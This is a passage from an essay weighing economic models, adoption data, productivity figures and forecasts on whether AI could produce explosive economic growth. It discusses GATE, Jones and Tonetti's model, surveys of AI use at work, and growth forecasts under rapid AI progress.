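The speed of automation probably explains more of the high growth at 30 percent automation. If AI took over 30 percent of human tasks in five years, it would take over about 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, four times the historical rate. With GATE's σ, and with displaced workers moving to the other 70 percent of tasks, the effective supply of labour could rise to about two and a half times its old level, which is 20 percent a year over five years. It would then stop rising unless AI took over more tasks, so the high growth may be a single large, quick jump.

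Automation also means different things in the two models. According to Potlogea and Ho, full automation in GATE means that AI systems can do every labour task, whether or not they do. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to consider how many producers had actually automated a task, so their historical rate already includes slow adoption. Jones and Tonetti's model would therefore need a higher rate if AI spreads faster than earlier machines did. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, automation in GATE's sense may not lead to growth as directly as it does in the model.

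At its standard settings, GATE produces growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding two of the obstacles, uncaptured benefits and investors' doubts, lowers this only to about 15 percent of world output, and Potlogea and Ho are not sure why real investors spend so much less. The mismatch is serious because, in the model, this spending creates the AI workforce that drives growth.

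GATE also leaves out slow diffusion and the robots needed for physical work. Other omissions, such as general technological progress and software that improves itself without more computing power, make it too cautious. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable to be certain of explosive growth or nearly certain that it won't happen. GATE supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular date for explosive growth.

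### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, so the model leaves out research aimed at bottlenecks, which Coey expects to happen. Even under the weak-link argument, researchers have a reason to target bottlenecks, because the scarcest tasks earn the highest returns. Coey would also add a separate stock of digital workers that investors could expand directly, but admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

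*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with several research fields, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software might help chip designers, and better chips would then speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. But new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to outweigh this increasing difficulty.

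In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This is the strongest theoretical challenge to the view that AI must automate most of the economy before growth can accelerate sharply. However, the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and its result survives bottlenecks only if AI takes over tasks "sufficiently fast". The main dispute is about that speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds another reason for caution. If some experiments must wait for the results of others, running many more AI researchers at once will not speed up progress in proportion.

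Bayesian Investor makes a simpler objection and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The argument is that general-purpose robots, predicted for about 2030, would match people at physical work. The value of σ would then matter little, because the remaining bottlenecks, such as energy, would mostly not involve human labour. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones and Tonetti's model should produce the same high growth under these assumptions. The timing is much less certain, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones.

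Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. In a model with a single low elasticity of substitution (σ), all of these are essential to the whole economy. But losing electricians would disrupt the economy far more than losing professional footballers. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much the last few human tasks could hold back everything else, unless people choose to spend much more on them.

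### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows explosive growth, but argue that five assumptions must all hold for it to happen in practice. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in making it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI has to automate research and so make technology advance explosively.

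The investment condition is a fair criticism of GATE, given the $25 trillion figure. The condition about cyberattacks also follows from the weak-link argument. Jones warns that if an economy is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm, and that an AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone hack the financial system. AI could therefore cause harm quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly.

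The condition about research looks too strict, since Trammell and Korinek found that automating production could be enough. A list of five requirements can also make growth seem less likely than it is if readers treat them as independent. Five independent requirements with a 70 percent chance each would all be met only 17 percent of the time. These requirements are related, though, because an AI able to automate research could probably automate much other work, and the profits would attract investment.

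The spending condition is harder to get around. Moll and Imas's exceptions include scarce physical inputs such as land, whose supply intelligence cannot increase, and relational goods, which people buy partly because another person provides them. A customer may not want a robot carer even if it does the job perfectly.

A permanent bottleneck limits how rich an economy can become, but the economy can still grow very fast before it reaches that limit. Suppose that 3 percent of tasks always need people, σ is 0.3, and machines can do unlimited amounts of everything else. In Jones and Tonetti's model, moving all workers into those remaining tasks would raise output roughly eighteenfold from its 2023 level, even if people never got any better at them. Growth would average about 5 percent a year if that took 60 years, and 21 percent if it took 15.

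## What adoption data, productivity figures and forecasts show

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists can compare these arguments with data on how people use AI and what they produce with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues review evidence on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. They find that AI use is growing rapidly, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs look small and mixed, with some signs of an effect among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. The effects on productivity also look small.

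The paper came out in November, but most of its analysis dates from June, so it covers little of the autumn's progress. It says that AI will probably raise productivity a great deal and for a long time, and that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us". It doesn't treat the small effects as a forecast.

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far comes from building data centres, which has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimate that spending on software, data centres and computers contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, although equipment imports offset much of this in some quarters. Construction adds to GDP even if the finished data centres are never useful, so this growth doesn't show how AI affects the rest of the economy.

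### How much people use AI at work

Estimates of adoption differ widely. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives suggested that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counts. A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight, and large firms are more likely to use AI. The 78 percent includes everyone at an adopting firm, even people who don't use AI themselves.

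Hours of use are a better guide to how much people rely on AI at work. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about this since August 2024. They first estimated that people used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours, the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted and that VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* reported at the time. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gave a range of 1 to 5 percent for late 2024. The economists now publish a single figure for each quarter, so comparing the first range with the latest figure would exaggerate the increase.

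The table separates the hours in which people used AI from the hours it saved them. The figures come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The last row is hours saved divided by hours of use.

| | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
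| Share of work hours in which people used generative AI | 4.1 percent | 6.3 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.4 percent | 2.2 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Time saved per hour of use | about 21 minutes | about 21 minutes | about 24 minutes |

Hours of AI use grew by about half in a year and a half and then fell back. The share of workers using AI for their jobs also fell, from 45.2 percent in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*) to 40.5 percent in August, almost exactly its level the previous November. One low reading could reflect the season or the particular people who answered, but these figures don't appear to show adoption accelerating.

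AI systems improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but an hour of use saved only slightly more time in 2026 than in 2024. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that better models don't by themselves change how people work. But the survey is a weak test of that argument. Workers estimate how many more hours they would have needed last week without AI, and the highest answer is "more than 4". A programmer whose agents did a month's work in a week would choose the same answer as a colleague who saved five hours. If AI's gains went mainly to a small group of very heavy users, the survey would miss most of them.

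If the figures are accurate, the share of hours saved rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, AI added about 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, which is close to Cowen's half a point. The gain was smaller if they took longer breaks or had to wait for colleagues.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe current adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. This pattern supports the diffusion argument better than low overall use does. If some workers use AI for a task, it can presumably help with that task, so AI's lack of ability is unlikely to explain why most others doing very similar work don't use it.

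### Productivity and what the statistics miss

US output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The two figures imply an annual rate of about 1.6 percent in the three quarters before. Swings of that size could easily hide an effect from AI of a few tenths of a percentage point.

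Economists disagree about whether national productivity figures show any effect from AI. Alex Imas, Moll's co-author, wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March that a large upward revision to the data showed signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues accept that productivity growth has risen in recent years but think the rise mostly began before generative AI spread. Even if they are right, AI could now be helping to sustain the rise.

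Comparing industries is more informative. Soto and colleagues grouped industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Information, finance, and professional and business services were the most exposed, while construction, transport and hospitality were among the least. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but the trend in each group has been fairly steady over time, so AI is probably not the main cause of the difference. A widening gap would be an early sign of AI's effect.

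Experiments with individual workers find gains from AI, but they usually time a single task, and a firm may gain little if the delay is in another part of the work. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Brian Elliott of the workplace consultancy Charter says that AI has made writing code faster but has not sped up deciding what to do with the code. Some banks are holding back because they could be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want. Anthropic listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth when it filed to go public. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list its risks, but it is still unusual for an AI developer to agree with the sceptics on this.

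Peck also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who concluded that AI had produced "zero financial payoff" for large American companies outside technology. He based this on their flat profit margins and revenue per worker. Output could still have risen, because if competing firms all cut costs and lowered prices to match, customers would gain while profit margins and revenue per worker hardly moved.

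Executives surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains, but the measured gains lagged behind the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

Part of that lag may come from the statistics. Statisticians often infer the output of a service from its revenue. If AI halves the price of a legal contract and lawyers write just as many, revenue halves, and output appears to fall unless statisticians adjust fully for the lower price. Statisticians also count only part of what firms spend on reorganising and on new methods. Korinek and colleagues point out that GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home. Some people use generative AI only outside work. A parent who gets good advice from a free chatbot is better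 off, but GDP barely changes.

Such omissions could hide a gain of half a percentage point a year but not, plausibly, growth of 30 percent, so the statistics do show that explosive growth hasn't begun. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is coming. The gains from electricity and computers arrived years after the investment, and the first years of a rapid acceleration could show equally little gain.

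### AI laboratories and scientists

Adoption should be easiest at AI companies. Their staff understand the technology, their managers want them to use it, and they rarely need a regulator's permission to change how they do research. If slow adoption were the only obstacle, these companies should already be speeding up a great deal, so their experience is mostly a test of the bottleneck argument.

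In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, so adoption there is substantial. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The overall rate rose quickly, but it doesn't measure how much sooner OpenAI will have its next model, because that also depends on the tasks where agents fail and on experiments that need scarce computing power.

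Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities rose at a steady rate. Its newest model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

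A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The index is stronger evidence because it tracks progress over time, while the interview gives one executive's impression. But the index could lag if AI's help became important only recently.

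Scientists outside the laboratories describe a similar problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. That is about 17 percent of a 40-hour week, eight times the share in the American workforce as a whole. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

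Scientists with more ideas to choose from can test the most promising ones first and learn more from each experiment, so a longer backlog doesn't mean that science has slowed down. But the number of experiments they can run still limits how much they gain from extra ideas, much as Cowen argued about drug approval.

### Growth forecasts

Forecasts can address the longer term if they separate what AI will be able to do from how those abilities will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to do this, first asking people for their ordinary forecasts of the American economy, then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

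In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI performs the task as cheaply and reliably as people do, so the scenario assumes that developers have closed the capability–reliability gap. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could still delay actual use.

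| Group and assumption | Median forecast of annual American GDP growth |
|---|---|
| Each of the five groups, ordinary forecast | 2.5 percent |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5 percent |
| All experts, rapid AI progress | about 4 percent |

The ordinary forecast is above the official and private forecasts of about 2 percent, and the general public gave the same figure as the experts. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, so the forecast doesn't depend on a belief that AI will stall. Economists cited adoption delays, possible infrastructure bottlenecks, an ageing population and the history of earlier technologies as reasons for their caution. We can't tell from their answers how much of the expected shortfall comes from delay and how much from bottlenecks.

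The forecasts under rapid progress are surprisingly low for such capable machines. The experts also expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress, down from 62 percent today. They therefore imagine an economy where machines are better than people at most tasks and most adults still work or look for work. Slow diffusion or a preference for human workers could produce that outcome. Respondents may also have found it hard to imagine such an unfamiliar economy, and their forecasts under rapid progress did vary much more than their ordinary ones.

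By 2030, AI raises American GDP by 1.6 percent in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, 8.3 percent in their middle scenario and 32 percent in their extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Today's data can do little to settle which scenario is right, because almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues likewise say that the muted effects on jobs so far could mean that AI's impact will stay modest or that a much larger change has only begun.

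The modest scenario already looks a little low. American workers report that AI saves them 2.1 percent of their hours, so a gain of only 1.6 percent by 2030 would mean that they waste some of the saved time or that AI's contribution grows very little. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so the gain could exceed even the extreme scenario.

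Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's growth model, expects the largest changes to come later. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The bet on American growth of 15 percent in one year ends in 2033, seven years before Erdil's median date. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth in 2030 would come close to winning the bet for MacAskill's side. Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, said in a post there, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, that he would side with Moll. The odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth, but they are a poor guide to what economists in general expect, because the deal was among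 five people and one of them, Andrew Ho, put up $200,000 of the $240,000 on Moll's side.

Recent forecasts about AI give some reason to expect surprises. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

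Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument for slow diffusion holds however fast AI improves, so test scores are not evidence against it. Revenue is harder to reconcile with their argument because it reflects how much customers are paying for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. That is still only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

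Better forecasts of AI's abilities might not change growth forecasts much. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent if AI progress was rapid. If they became certain of rapid progress and changed nothing else, their forecast would rise by about one percentage point. Growth of 10 or 30 percent would mean that they had also badly misjudged how capable AI affects an economy, and Todd's scores don't measure that judgement.
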